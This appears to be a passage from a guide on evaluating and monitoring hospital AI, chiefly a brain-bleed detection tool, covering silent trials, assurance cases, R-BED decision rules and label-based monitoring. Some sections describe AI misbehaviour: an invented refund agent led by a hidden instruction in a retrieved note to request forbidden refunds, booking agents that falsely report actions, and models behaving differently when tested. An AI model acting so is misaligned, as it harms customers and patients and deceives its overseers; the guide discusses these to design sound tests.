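An average can hide a serious weakness. *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection with varying dose* describes a test of commercial software on a phantom (a physical model of a patient's head) containing three aneurysms. Over the range of scanner settings, the software marked one aneurysm 93 per cent of the time, another 75 per cent and the third 2 per cent. The average, 57 per cent, was not close to any of these rates. Neuroradiologists could see all three aneurysms except at the lowest doses.

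For the brain-bleed tool, sensible subgroups include scanner, age group, sex, time of day, and type and size of bleed. Seven of the eight bleeds that the tool missed in Denmark were small, up to about 6 mm. The hospital should name the main subgroups in advance, because the more subgroups it checks, the more likely it is that some will look unusual by chance. With ten independent subgroups, there's a 40 per cent probability that at least one 95 per cent interval excludes the true value.

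### Silent running and a limited trial

The offline test cannot show whether scans reach the tool overnight. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework for radiology AI, therefore recommends a limited trial between offline testing and full deployment. Before the trial, many hospitals run the tool silently on live scans, without showing its output to the people treating the patients.

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British example in which a chest X-ray tool ran silently while radiologists worked as usual. Staff reviewed its output afterwards and used the findings to choose settings and prepare the safety case. The output could not influence care, so there was no risk of radiologists relying on it too much or delaying a patient because of it.

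Two weeks of silent running in the emergency department would produce about 280 scans and 28 bleeds, too few to measure sensitivity precisely but enough to reveal many technical faults. If the tool found only 20 of the 28 bleeds, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would be 53 to 85 per cent, entirely below the 92 per cent from the offline test, and the hospital would have good reason to look for a cause. For example, the live system may be sending the tool a different set of images from those in the archive. The hospital should also agree beforehand who reviews the silent output, how soon, and what that person does on finding a bleed that the radiologist missed.

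Silent trials vary widely in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 trials and reports that most measured technical performance, but far fewer checked the output against a reference answer established on site. Few discussed how people would work with the tool. There are no formal guidelines yet, but Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* describes an international project to write some.

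In the limited trial, radiologists see the flags for the first time. The hospital could switch the tool on in alternate weeks and compare how long scans with a bleed wait with and without it. This is fairer than comparing the trial with the previous month, when staffing may have been different. The hospital should also check the bleeds the tool missed. Suppose a scan with a missed bleed is third in the queue and two flagged scans move ahead of it. If each reading takes ten minutes, that patient waits 20 minutes longer than without the tool. The hospital needs a rule for when to stop the trial and a way to return to the old reading order immediately.

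### Testing people and the tool together

A tool's accuracy is a poor guide to what people will do with it. In Denmark, a first-year radiology resident who read the same scans without help did better than the tool, achieving a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of 91 per cent. A hospital where a resident reads every emergency scan within minutes might gain nothing from the tool. However, the resident worked normal hours and might have done worse at the end of a night shift.

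Antulov and colleagues also cite a study in which a brain-bleed tool helped doctors without radiology training more than it helped radiologists. A test with the hospital's two keenest neuroradiologists would therefore reveal little about how the tool affects the residents who cover nights. The hospital could ask several residents to read the same old scans twice, some weeks apart, once with the tool's flags and once without. The scans should include some that the tool gets wrong. If residents miss more of the bleeds the tool failed to flag when they can see its output, they are relying on it too much.

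Published studies seldom examine workflow, equity or subgroups, so a buyer will usually have to collect this evidence itself. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, reviewed 275 records and found measures of workflow in 4.7 per cent and analyses of equity or subgroups in 7.3 per cent. Their selection process favoured records that mentioned implementation or prospective testing, so the percentages in the wider literature may be lower.

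### Generative systems

The letter assistant needs a different kind of test because there is no single correct letter. The hospital can still write claims that a test could refute, such as "no draft contains a wrong medicine, dose or date" and "every draft includes the follow-up plan". Clinicians then check drafts for old cases against these claims. Wells and colleagues warn that the usual measures of validity often cannot be applied to generative AI, and suggest user feedback and expert review instead. Listing specific errors to check for makes expert review easier to repeat.

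The wording of the prompt is part of the configured system, so if the hospital tests one prompt and deploys another, it has not tested the system it deploys. *Diagnostic Role of ChatGPT in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* reports that a general chatbot detected bleeds on CT with a sensitivity of 89.9 per cent, while an earlier study with a different prompt found 79.2 per cent. The studies differed in other ways too, so the prompt may not explain the gap.

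The same prompt can also produce different letters on different runs. NAAIMES notes that outputs vary even at "temperature zero", the setting meant to remove random choice, and recommends several runs per case. The resulting score depends heavily on how the hospital combines those runs. Suppose each draft has a 90 per cent chance of being free of errors, independently of the others. In five runs, the chance that at least one draft is free of errors is 99.999 per cent, while the chance that all five are is 59 per cent. Some suppliers may quote the first kind of score. A clinician who receives one draft per patient needs the 90 per cent figure for a single draft, along with a list of the cases in which errors recur.

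Marking thousands of drafts by hand is slow, so evaluators often have another language model do it. NAAIMES advises checking such a grader against human judgements on a representative sample. The rate of agreement alone isn't enough. If 2 per cent of drafts contain a serious error, a grader that passes every draft will agree with the clinicians 98 per cent of the time while missing every serious error.

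The hospital needs to know two rates: how many of the bad drafts the grader catches, and how many good ones it wrongly rejects. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of the bad drafts and rejects 5 per cent of the good ones. When 2 per cent of drafts are bad, it will report (0.02 × 0.80) + (0.98 × 0.05), or 6.5 per cent, more than three times the true rate. The hospital can work backwards to the true rate if it knows the grader's error rates on similar letters:

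true rate = (reported rate − wrong rejections) ÷ (share caught − wrong rejections) = (0.065 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02

Serious errors are rare, so the checking sample should include drafts in which clinicians have planted errors. For dates and doses, an ordinary program that compares the draft with the record may be more dependable than any model.

If the hospital tests 300 cases and finds no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. If p is the failure rate, the chance of 300 independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 0.01. When no test fails, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. In a clinic that sends 120 letters a day, a 1 per cent rate would mean more than one serious error a day before anyone checks the letters. The hospital would need about 3,000 tests without a serious error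 to bring the limit down to 0.1 per cent, and a single failure in 300 would raise it from 1 to about 1.6 per cent. Ten runs on each of 30 cases do not count as 300 independent tests, because a case that is easy once will probably be easy every time.

NAAIMES also warns that some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently, so test cases should look as much like real work as possible.

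### Agents

If the assistant later books appointments as well as drafting letters, it becomes an agent, and the hospital has to test both its answers and its actions. An agent may report that it has booked a scan when it has booked nothing, or it may book the right scan but cancel another patient's to make room. The tester therefore has to inspect the appointment book itself for the correct booking and any unintended changes.

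These tests need a copy of the booking system with invented patients and no connection to the real system. The cases should include ordinary requests, impossible ones, records with conflicting dates, and a booking system that stops responding halfway through. The hospital might require the agent to stay within its permissions in 300 varied cases and to ask a clerk for help whenever two instructions conflict. The hospital should keep complete logs, because an agent can reach the right result in a way that would be dangerous elsewhere, such as by opening the records of patients unrelated to the request.

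NAAIMES mostly excludes agents from its guidance because they raise further questions, such as how reliable they are over many steps and how to set up the test environment. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from its Singapore counterpart on testing whole systems. The Singapore institute discusses measuring both the outcome and how the system reached it, and combining fixed rules, model graders and human judgement. For the booking agent, a fixed rule could check the date, a model could read the log for odd behaviour, and a clerk could review anything either one flagged.

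### The cost of local testing and the case for sharing it

Two radiologists who each read 1,000 scans at three minutes per scan will need 100 hours in total. A large hospital can probably find that time. A small one that does five emergency head scans a day would need about 200 days to collect 100 scans with bleeds, and by then the supplier may have released a new version.

AISI also summarises advice from the French institute to start with a light test, after asking what decision the test will inform and what result would change that decision. The small hospital could run the tool on 30 consecutive archived bleeds. If the tool missed 11, the interval would be 46 to 78 per cent, wholly below the 80 per cent minimum, and the hospital could stop there. Stopping early for failure does not make a bad tool more likely to pass. If the tool missed two or three, the result would be inconclusive and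 the hospital could collect more cases.

Small hospitals could also share the work. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) argues that better evaluation could reduce the cost of operating AI and make trusted AI more accessible. Radiology departments already have some of what they would need to work together. The ACR describes the sites in its recognition programme as a learning community that supports its members, and AHRA, an association for imaging managers, notes that thousands of facilities already take part in the ACR's data registries. Health systems can also run a joint test without sharing patient data. In Wong and colleagues' study, each health system ran the same analysis on its own records, and the researchers pooled only the results.

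If five small hospitals each contributed 20 bleeds, they would have 100 between them and could estimate the tool's average sensitivity about as well as the large hospital did. They could also share the protocol, the expert readers and a list of known failures. They should withhold the test scans from the supplier.

A good average would not show that the tool works at all five hospitals. If it found 19 of 20 bleeds at four hospitals and 12 of 20 at the fifth, the total would be 88 of 100, just enough to pass. The fifth hospital's interval would be 39 to 78 per cent, which clearly fails. The hospitals should therefore look at each site's results before pooling them, and each should calculate its own positive predictive value.

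It is probably best for hospitals to share the expensive work of measuring accuracy and for each to do its own silent running. Even a small hospital can learn a lot from two weeks of it. Seventy scans would include only about seven bleeds, too few to estimate accuracy reliably, but if 15 of the 70 scans never reached the tool, the hospital could tell that something was wrong without statistical analysis.

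## Deciding whether the evidence supports deployment

The brain-bleed tool passed its offline test overall, but the test didn't establish how well it works on the ageing scanner. Suppose the hospital has since run the tool silently for two weeks and must now decide whether radiologists may see its flags.

### Result, judgement and authorisation

Srivastava keeps separate records of the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the deployment decision. For the hospital, the result is that the tool flagged 92 of 100 bleeds. The assessment is a judgement of how strongly this result supports the claim that the tool will flag enough bleeds in future. The decision is a named person's authorisation to use the tool under stated conditions for a stated period.

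A good test result does not establish that the claim is supported or that the hospital should deploy the system. If staff had picked easy scans for the test, the count could be correct without supporting the claim. Even if the evidence is sound, the hospital may have reason to refuse deployment if too few radiologists work at night to act on the flags.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) separates a measurement from the useful conclusion drawn from it. A hospital might find that its tool flagged 92 of 100 archived bleeds and conclude that it will flag at least 80 per cent of bleeds next year. That conclusion assumes, among other things, that next year's patients will resemble those in the archive, and the hospital should write down its reasons for believing they will.

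### Judging an item of evidence

Evidence has to be relevant to the use and version in question. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives the example of a program that decides whether software has passed its tests. Its developers checked it thoroughly against the previous version of the software, but the requirements have since changed slightly. The old results don't show how the program handles the changed requirements. Similarly, a test of version 4.0 of the brain-bleed tool supports a claim about version 4.1 only if the hospital knows what the supplier changed.

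The evidence must also be precise enough for the decision, and the 20 bleeds from the ageing scanner were too few for that. The age of the evidence matters mainly because of what may have changed since it was collected. A month-old test is already out of date if the supplier replaced the model last week.

It also matters who produced the evidence. Srivastava grades independence from I0 to I3:

- I0: the team that builds or operates the system
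- I1: a separate team in the same reporting line
- I2: an independent part of the organisation with its own reporting line
- I3: an outside party with no commercial stake in the outcome.

A test by the radiology department that wants the tool would be I0, as would the supplier's own figures. Independent evidence can still be wrong, for example if an outside laboratory tests the tool on the wrong kind of patient.

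The hardest question is what would have shown the claim to be false. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if nobody counts the failures along the way. They suggest comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

strength of evidence = probability of the result if the claim is true ÷ probability of the result if it is false

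Suppose a good tool has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and an inadequate one 80 per cent. The good tool is about 200 times as likely as the inadequate one to find exactly 92 of 100 bleeds, but only about twice as likely to find exactly 18 of 20. The second result is therefore weak evidence that a tool is good, even though 92 and 90 per cent look similar. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend calculating such figures, because a rough judgement of high, medium or low is often enough to expose weak evidence.

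### Claims, arguments and defeaters

An assurance case brings these judgements together in a structured argument. Engineers usually call it a safety case when its claim is about safety. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to the aftermath of disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the case as a tree. The main claim is at the top, smaller claims support it, and evidence supports those. Each join includes an argument that the lower claims are enough to establish the one above. This often requires an extra claim that the list of lower claims is complete. If the hospital argues that the tool is safe because it has dealt with four risks, it also has to explain why there are no others.

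A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types, which could arise for the brain-bleed tool as follows:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a report that version 4.1 missed many bleeds at another hospital.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as the discovery that the radiologists who set the reference answers had seen the tool's flags.
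- An undercutting defeater is a gap in the reasoning. The tool may find bleeds reliably, for example, but patients gain nothing if nobody looks at the reading list at night.

*Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, bases confidence in an assurance case on the doubts that have been eliminated. On this view, another thousand scans from the newer scanner would add little confidence, while 50 more scans of bleeds from the old one could remove a specific doubt.

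Bloomfield and colleagues treat a claim as unsupported while any defeater against it is true or uninvestigated, which makes the top claim unsupported too. An unsupported claim may still be true. To address a defeater, the team can show that it is wrong, change the system or the argument, or openly accept a small remaining risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) likewise calls a case incomplete until someone has dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

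Hawkins adds that some doubts call for rules on how people operate the system, or for monitoring. In his example of an insulin pump, the list of hazards omits allergic reactions to the pump's materials, although earlier pumps had caused them. The developers add the hazard and a new claim about it. Because other hazards may also be missing, they set up a way for users to report new ones.

### A short case for the brain-bleed tool

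The hospital's top claim is that version 4.1, at its current alert setting, can safely help set the reading order for adult emergency head scans from both scanners. Four smaller claims support it. The whole example is invented, including the silent-running figures.

| Claim | Evidence | Main defeater | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool flags enough bleeds on both scanners | 92 of 100 in the offline test | The ageing scanner's result, 18 of 20, is too imprecise | Unsupported |
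| False alarms are tolerable | 90 of 900 scans in the offline test | Current scans may differ from archived ones, but silent running gave a similar rate, 27 of 252 | Supported |
| Results arrive in time | 277 of 280 within five minutes in silent running | The link to the reading list may fail, but an alarm tells staff to return to the old order | Supported |
| Nobody waits dangerously long because other scans move ahead | None yet | A scan with a missed bleed could drop down the list | Unsupported |

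Two claims are unsupported, so the top claim is unsupported too, and the hospital should not approve full use. But it can look for a narrower claim that the evidence supports.

The hospital first limits the flags to the newer scanner, on which the tool found 74 of 80 bleeds. The 95 per cent interval is 85 to 97 per cent, above the 80 per cent minimum. But this restriction creates a new defeater, because scans from the ageing scanner can no longer be flagged and flagged scans from the newer one will overtake them. A patient with a bleed who is scanned on the ageing scanner could be worse off than if the hospital had never bought the tool.

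The hospital therefore adds a timer to the reading-list software. Any head scan that has waited 40 minutes goes to the top, regardless of which scanner it came from or whether the tool flagged it. Staff test the timer with 60 dummy scans, and all 60 move up. The timer also limits the delay for missed bleeds from the newer scanner, if a radiologist is free to read them.

The medical director, who did not request or test the tool, can now give conditional approval:

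- Radiologists see flags from the newer scanner in alternate weeks for 12 weeks, and still read every scan.
- The tool runs silently on the ageing scanner.
- The timer stays on, and staff switch the flags off if it fails or if too few radiologists are on duty.
- By week six, the project team tests the tool on 50 more archived bleeds from the ageing scanner.
- Approval lapses after 12 weeks, or earlier if anyone changes the software version or the alert setting.

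The archive is the quickest source of those 50 bleeds. The ageing scanner picks up only about two every five days, so collecting them through silent running would take four months. If waiting times in the trial meet the criteria, the medical director can approve routine use on the newer scanner, and it can be extended to the ageing scanner once that scanner passes its own test.

Health authorities also give conditional approvals. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to help clinical decision making in stroke* (2024), guidance for Britain's National Health Service, allows hospitals to use three products on brain scans of people with suspected stroke while more evidence is generated. A health professional must review the scans, and hospitals should keep their existing reporting procedures. NICE wants more research on ten other products. It has set no fixed date for reviewing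 the guidance, but will review it if new evidence is likely to change it. A single hospital is probably safer setting an end date, because a temporary approval can easily become permanent if nobody has to renew it.

### Confirmation bias and independent challenge

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass. Hawkins reports safety researcher Nancy Leveson's objection that such cases encourage confirmation bias, because the writers start from the conclusion that the system is safe and look for support. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

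The Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006, had a safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official review of the accident, called the result "paper safety" because the work had produced a lot of paperwork saying the aircraft was safe but had missed obvious risks.

Defenders of assurance cases reply that looking for defeaters can be part of the method. Hawkins wants developers to challenge each level of the argument before they build the next, and people who did not help write the case to challenge it again afterwards. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a separate team to write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. That team has an easier task because it needs only one strong defeater.

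In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record for each defeater, covering who raised the doubt and how, the assumptions behind it, its severity, the response, and any risk that remains. They found that some published defeaters amounted to little more than "unless it doesn't work". One of their own cards, for a drone, is much more specific. The safety argument assumed that several sensors would back one another up, but combining badly calibrated sensors could amplify their errors.

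Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team lists many minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones. Defeaters plausibly reduce bias, and *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) cites several reports of practitioners using them for that purpose on real systems. But Hawkins illustrates his method with only a simplified example, and Gohar and colleagues have yet to study how users work with the cards. An assessor can at least check who raised each defeater and whether any changed the system or the decision. If the team raised every defeater itself and dismissed them all, the assessor should ask for an independent challenge.

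### Decision rules in R-BED

Bias can also affect the final decision, when someone judges whether the remaining doubts matter. R-BED limits this discretion with fixed rules, though Srivastava states that nobody has empirically validated any part of the method.

Each important claim gets one of four statuses. "Supported" applies only to the population, version, period and conditions tested. "Refuted" means sound evidence shows a violation, and "unresolved" means the evidence is inadequate. "Not applicable" requires a written reason. If the claim is about a failure rate, the team must set the highest acceptable rate before testing, and the upper confidence limit for the failure rate must not exceed it.

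R-BED also grades how well an organisation has shown that a safeguard works. For the hospital's timer, the levels would be:

| Level | What the hospital has shown |
|---|---|
| L0, present | The timer exists |
| L1, designed | A reviewer has confirmed that the AI tool cannot override it and that it fails safely |
| L2, observed | It has met a preset standard in realistic tests |
| L3, verified | An independent party has verified those results |

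A safeguard against severe or irreversible harm counts only if it reaches at least L2, and Srivastava expects L3. The test with 60 dummy scans would bring the timer to L2 if the hospital had reviewed the design, set the standard beforehand and included realistic faults. Human review likewise counts only if reviewers have caught planted errors while handling a normal workload and can block the action.

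There are five possible decisions. *Deploy* allows use within stated limits. *Restrict* allows use only under tighter conditions while evidence is incomplete. *Escalate* refers the decision to someone with more authority. *Remediate* requires a fix and an independent retest. *Stop* suspends or retires the system.

An organisation cannot choose Deploy if an important claim is refuted, or if a claim connected to severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. It can still choose Restrict, but only if a proven safeguard stops that harm from reaching people. Limiting the system to 5 per cent of cases would not be enough, because this reduces the number of people exposed but does not protect those who are. The hospital's conditional approval would count as Restrict if the timer is an adequate safeguard, which depends on whether a 40-minute wait is clinically acceptable.

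### Expected loss from a failure

R-BED breaks down the expected loss from one kind of failure as follows:

expected loss = probability of failure × probability that the failure causes harm × average severity of that harm

Srivastava illustrates this with an invented AI agent that fails in 4 per cent of sessions. Without an independent check, 80 per cent of failures cause harm, with an average loss of 60 units. The expected loss per session is 0.04 × 0.80 × 60 = 1.92 units. Adding a check on the server reduces the share of failures that cause harm to 1 per cent. The average loss rises to 70 units because the remaining harms are the larger ones, but the expected loss per session falls to 0.04 × 0.01 × 70 = 0.028 units. The agent fails as often as before, so a test that measured only its failure rate would not show the improvement.

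The formula leaves out harm that occurs without a failure. A patient with a brain tumour and no bleed correctly gets no flag, but may wait longer because flagged scans move ahead in the queue. The formula also gives an average, which can be small even when a rare disaster is possible. Srivastava therefore requires a separate review of severe scenarios, and does not allow a low expected loss to excuse a prohibited or irreversible harm.

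Combined safeguards may also protect less than they appear to. If one fails 10 per cent of the time, another fails 20 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, both will fail at once 2 per cent of the time. If they can fail for the same reason, such as an outage on a server they both use, that figure could be as high as 10 per cent.

### The refund agent

Srivastava applies the rules to an invented customer-service agent that answers questions and issues refunds. Refunds up to a set limit need authenticated approval, and larger ones are forbidden. Someone could hide an instruction in a note that the agent retrieves, causing it to request a large refund while sending the customer a sensible reply. A test that scored only the replies would miss the refund request.

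The acceptable limit for the two claims measured as rates is 10 per cent, which Srivastava considers suitable only for a restricted pilot.

| Claim | First test | Test after the fix | Final status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retrieved note cannot override refund policy | 3 of 20 notes led to a forbidden request | Notes still led to requests | Refuted |
| The server rejects refunds over the limit | 0 of 25 forced attempts succeeded; true rate could be 13.7% | 0 of 60; true rate could be 6.0% | Supported |
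| No unauthorised refund is ever completed | No realistic outcome data | No realistic outcome data | Unresolved |
| Account data go only to the right customer | Not reported | 0 of 60 forced attempts succeeded; true rate could be 6.0% | Supported |

After the first test, the agent is restricted to a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The 25 attempts without a failure are too few, because the upper limit on the failure rate is 13.7 per cent, above the 10 per cent threshold. The team adds an independent authorisation check on the server, and reviewers from outside the team run the second test. They also hold ten monitoring drills, all of which lead to action in time.

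The agent still can't go into general use, because nobody has realistic evidence on whether an unauthorised refund could be completed. The new decision is to run a pilot on 5 per cent of customer requests for 30 days, with human approval still required. The two server checks, one on refunds and one on account data, provide the protection. Approval for the pilot ends early if an over-limit refund goes through, a drill fails, or the model, tools or authorisation service change.

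Srivastava says that wider deployment must wait for evidence on unauthorised refunds and approval from the person responsible for the risk. Under the rules as written, the refuted claim about retrieved notes should also block it, unless the team fixes the weakness or replaces the claim with one about what the server allows. A limit of 6 per cent is also weak protection against a persistent attacker, because if 6 per cent of attempts succeeded, at least one of 100 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed.

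Even with explicit rules, a team has to choose between one-sided and two-sided limits before testing. Srivastava says 29 attempts without a failure are enough to support a 10 per cent limit. That is correct for a one-sided 95 per cent bound, but the two-sided intervals in the refund example require 36.

### How averages hide a disqualifying weakness

Some organisations instead rate a system or their own practices in several areas and average the ratings, often calling the result a maturity score. Suppose the hospital rates two brain-bleed tools from 0 to 5 and requires an average of at least 3.5:

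| Area | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds enough bleeds | 5 | 4 |
| Few false alarms | 5 | 4 |
| Staff training | 5 | 4 |
| Data security | 5 | 4 |
| Supplier support | 5 | 4 |
| Flags arrive before radiologists read the scans | 0 | 4 |
| **Average** | **4.2** | **4.0** |

Tool A has the higher average but is useless because its flags always arrive too late. Even if the last area is given double weight, tool A still passes with an average of 3.6. A rule that every essential area must score at least 3 would reject it. R-BED therefore does not score or average the areas it examines.

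Averages can also overstate confidence in an assurance case. Bloomfield and Rushby call confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon. If a case depends on 20 independent claims and the hospital is 95 per cent confident in each, the average is 95 per cent, but the hospital's confidence that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. A review they mention found that all 12 methods it examined for calculating confidence in such arguments could give implausible results. The hospital would do better to use these calculations to find weak claims than to set a pass mark.

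Scores are still useful for planning. A hospital with 40 AI tools can use them to see where training is poor or which departments need help. Strict rules also have a drawback, since they may keep a helpful tool from patients because of a doubt that turns out not to matter. Srivastava's untested hypothesis is that the R-BED rules would block decisions that experts consider unsupported without blocking many that they would accept. The hospital could start testing this by applying the rules to ten of its past decisions and asking clinicians who took no part in those decisions whether they agree with the results.

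## Monitoring performance in use

The medical director approved the brain-bleed tool based on archived scans and two weeks of silent running. Once radiologists see its flags, the patients, scanners and working habits can all change, so the hospital has to keep measuring how well the tool does its task.

### What to measure

NIST's report AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), surveys the state of this work. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts as well as staff from more than ten federal agencies. It is mainly about generative AI, but its six categories also suit the hospital's tool:

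| Category | Question | Example for the brain-bleed tool |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of bleeds flagged |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Share of scans with a result within five minutes |
| Human factors | Is the output clear and useful to people? | Whether radiologists open flagged scans first |
| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | Attempts to change the alert setting without permission |
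| Compliance | Does its use follow laws and rules? | Children's scans sent to an adult-only tool |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Waiting times across all the hospitals that use it |

*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026), written for UK departments, has a shorter list: people, process and product. A department checks whether staff use the tool as intended, whether the tool processes all the relevant scans promptly, and whether it finds what it should. A hospital with little time could start with these three checks and leave security to the team that already handles it.

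Workshop participants told NIST they lacked trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. They were often unsure what to measure, what baseline to use and how large a deviation should prompt action, and they rarely had reliable correct answers to compare outputs with. One said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues think this could mean researchers have neglected the subject. The comments show what worries practitioners, but not how common each problem is.

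The hospital can at least decide in advance what to do about an anomaly. For each measure, it can write down the normal range, who receives the alert and what that person checks first. If results start arriving late, for example, the imaging IT team would check the link to the reading list before anyone examines the model.

### True answers and expert review

The most direct method is to compare the tool's output with what turned out to be true. The Royal College of Radiologists prefers pathology results or the patient's final outcome as the reference, but accepts the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging. For a suspected brain bleed, the hospital could use a later scan or the discharge diagnosis. These references are incomplete, because doctors mostly rescan patients who are doing badly. A small bleed that both the tool and the radiologist missed may heal without anyone learning of it.

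Experts can fill some of the gap by rereading a sample of scans, though missed bleeds are hard to find this way. In a 30-day month, the emergency department takes about 600 head scans, and the tool should flag about 109 of them. Suppose experts check all 109 and find 55 bleeds. They then reread a random 100 of the other 491 scans, where any missed bleeds would be, and find one. This suggests about five missed bleeds among the 491 and a sensitivity of 92 per cent. But the 95 per cent interval for one in 100 is about 0.2 to 5.4 per cent, or between one and 27 missed bleeds, so the tool's sensitivity could be from 67 to 98 per cent.

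The experts would find more missed bleeds by focusing on doubtful scans, such as those that scored just below the alert setting. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests using a measure of the model's uncertainty to decide which cases people should review first. The hospital still needs the random sample, because a model can also be wrong when its measured uncertainty is low.

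### Labels from radiologists' reports

The hospital has a radiologist's report on every scan, so it can use the finding in the report as a surrogate label, a stand-in for the true answer. Reports are free text, and reading thousands of them by hand would take too long, but language models can now read them.

Assess-AI, the ACR's registry, uses this method. A participating hospital installs software that collects the tool's results, the report text, details of each scan and patient demographics. Before submitting the data, the hospital removes all identifying details except the scan date. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, the registry then sends the report to a commercial language model with a question such as whether the radiologist reports a bleed inside the skull. The model returns "positive" or "negative", and the registry records whether that answer agrees with the tool's result.

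ACR's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025) explains that a site can compare its rate of agreement with the national rate and its 95 per cent confidence interval, with monthly updates. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, advise sites to set thresholds that trigger a review of individual cases. A reviewer at the hospital can then compare the report and the tool's output with the scan to find out why they disagree.

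When bleeds are rare, the overall agreement rate changes little even if the tool misses many more of them. Per 1,000 emergency scans, the tool is right about 92 bleeds and 810 scans without a bleed, so its agreement with a perfect label is 90.2 per cent. If its sensitivity fell from 92 to 82 per cent, agreement would fall only to 89.2 per cent. The hospital should therefore keep a separate count of scans where the report mentions a bleed but the tool raised no flag.

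Errors in the labels also distort the results. Suppose the labels have a sensitivity of 97 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent, and their errors are independent of the tool's. The tool has a true sensitivity of 92 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, both in the emergency department and in the outpatient clinic that the hospital once considered.

| Per 10,000 scans | Emergency department | Outpatient clinic |
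|---|---|---|
| Scans with a bleed | 1,000 | 200 |
| Bleeds correctly labelled | 970 | 194 |
| Other scans wrongly labelled as bleeds | 90 | 98 |
| Total labelled as bleeds | 1,060 | 292 |
| Labelled bleeds that the tool flagged | 901 | 188 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 85% | 64% |

In the clinic, a third of the scans labelled as bleeds show no bleed. The tool correctly leaves most of these unflagged, but each counts as a miss, so a good tool looks poor. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated a perfect tool at 10 per cent prevalence. When the labels had a specificity of 90 per cent, the tool's apparent sensitivity was about 53 per cent. They advise prioritising specificity when writing prompts for rare findings.

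A hospital that knows the labels' error rates can correct for them in the same way as for an automated grader's errors:

true bleeds = (labelled bleeds − 0.01 × all scans) ÷ (0.97 − 0.01)

flagged bleeds = (flagged scans labelled as bleeds − 0.01 × all flagged scans) ÷ (0.97 − 0.01)

In the emergency department, the tool flags 1,820 of 10,000 scans. The formulas give (1,060 − 100) ÷ 0.96 = 1,000 true bleeds and (901 − 18) ÷ 0.96 = 920 flagged ones, so the corrected sensitivity is again 92 per cent. The hospital has to check some labels by hand to learn their error rates. It should check several hundred reports without a bleed, because a difference of one percentage point in specificity matters so much.

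The hospital should also use the same labelling method for its baseline. Otherwise it might compare an apparent sensitivity of 85 per cent with the 92 per cent from the offline test and look for a fault that does not exist.

### Published accuracy of report labels

ACR acknowledges in its FAQs that language models can hallucinate and be overconfident. It says it tests its prompts and monitors performance, but the FAQs give no error rates. The figures other groups have published for brain bleeds vary widely.

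*Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025) reports the best results. The study used ChatGPT to read reports from 37 US radiology practices. In a check of 200 scans, every report that ChatGPT labelled positive was positive, and 98.8 per cent of those it labelled negative were negative. But *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper, notes that all 200 were scans that the AI tool being monitored had flagged. The check therefore provides little evidence about reports on unflagged scans, which would include any bleeds the tool missed.

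Flanders and colleagues tried nine language models on reports of 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals. Two radiologists reviewed 1,726 of the reports by hand, mostly ones where the labels and the AI tool disagreed, and found 14 per cent too ambiguous or incomplete to classify. On the rest, one of the best models had a sensitivity of 85 per cent and a specificity of 72 per cent. These figures would probably be higher on ordinary reports, because the sample was deliberately difficult. The models often mistook swelling or bruising of the scalp for a bleed inside the skull, which a hospital could try to prevent with a clearer prompt.

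The tool's measured performance also depended on which labels it was compared with. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, it scored 0.52 against one language model's labels and 0.57 against the majority vote of all nine. The higher score does not prove that the majority's labels are more reliable, though they may well be.

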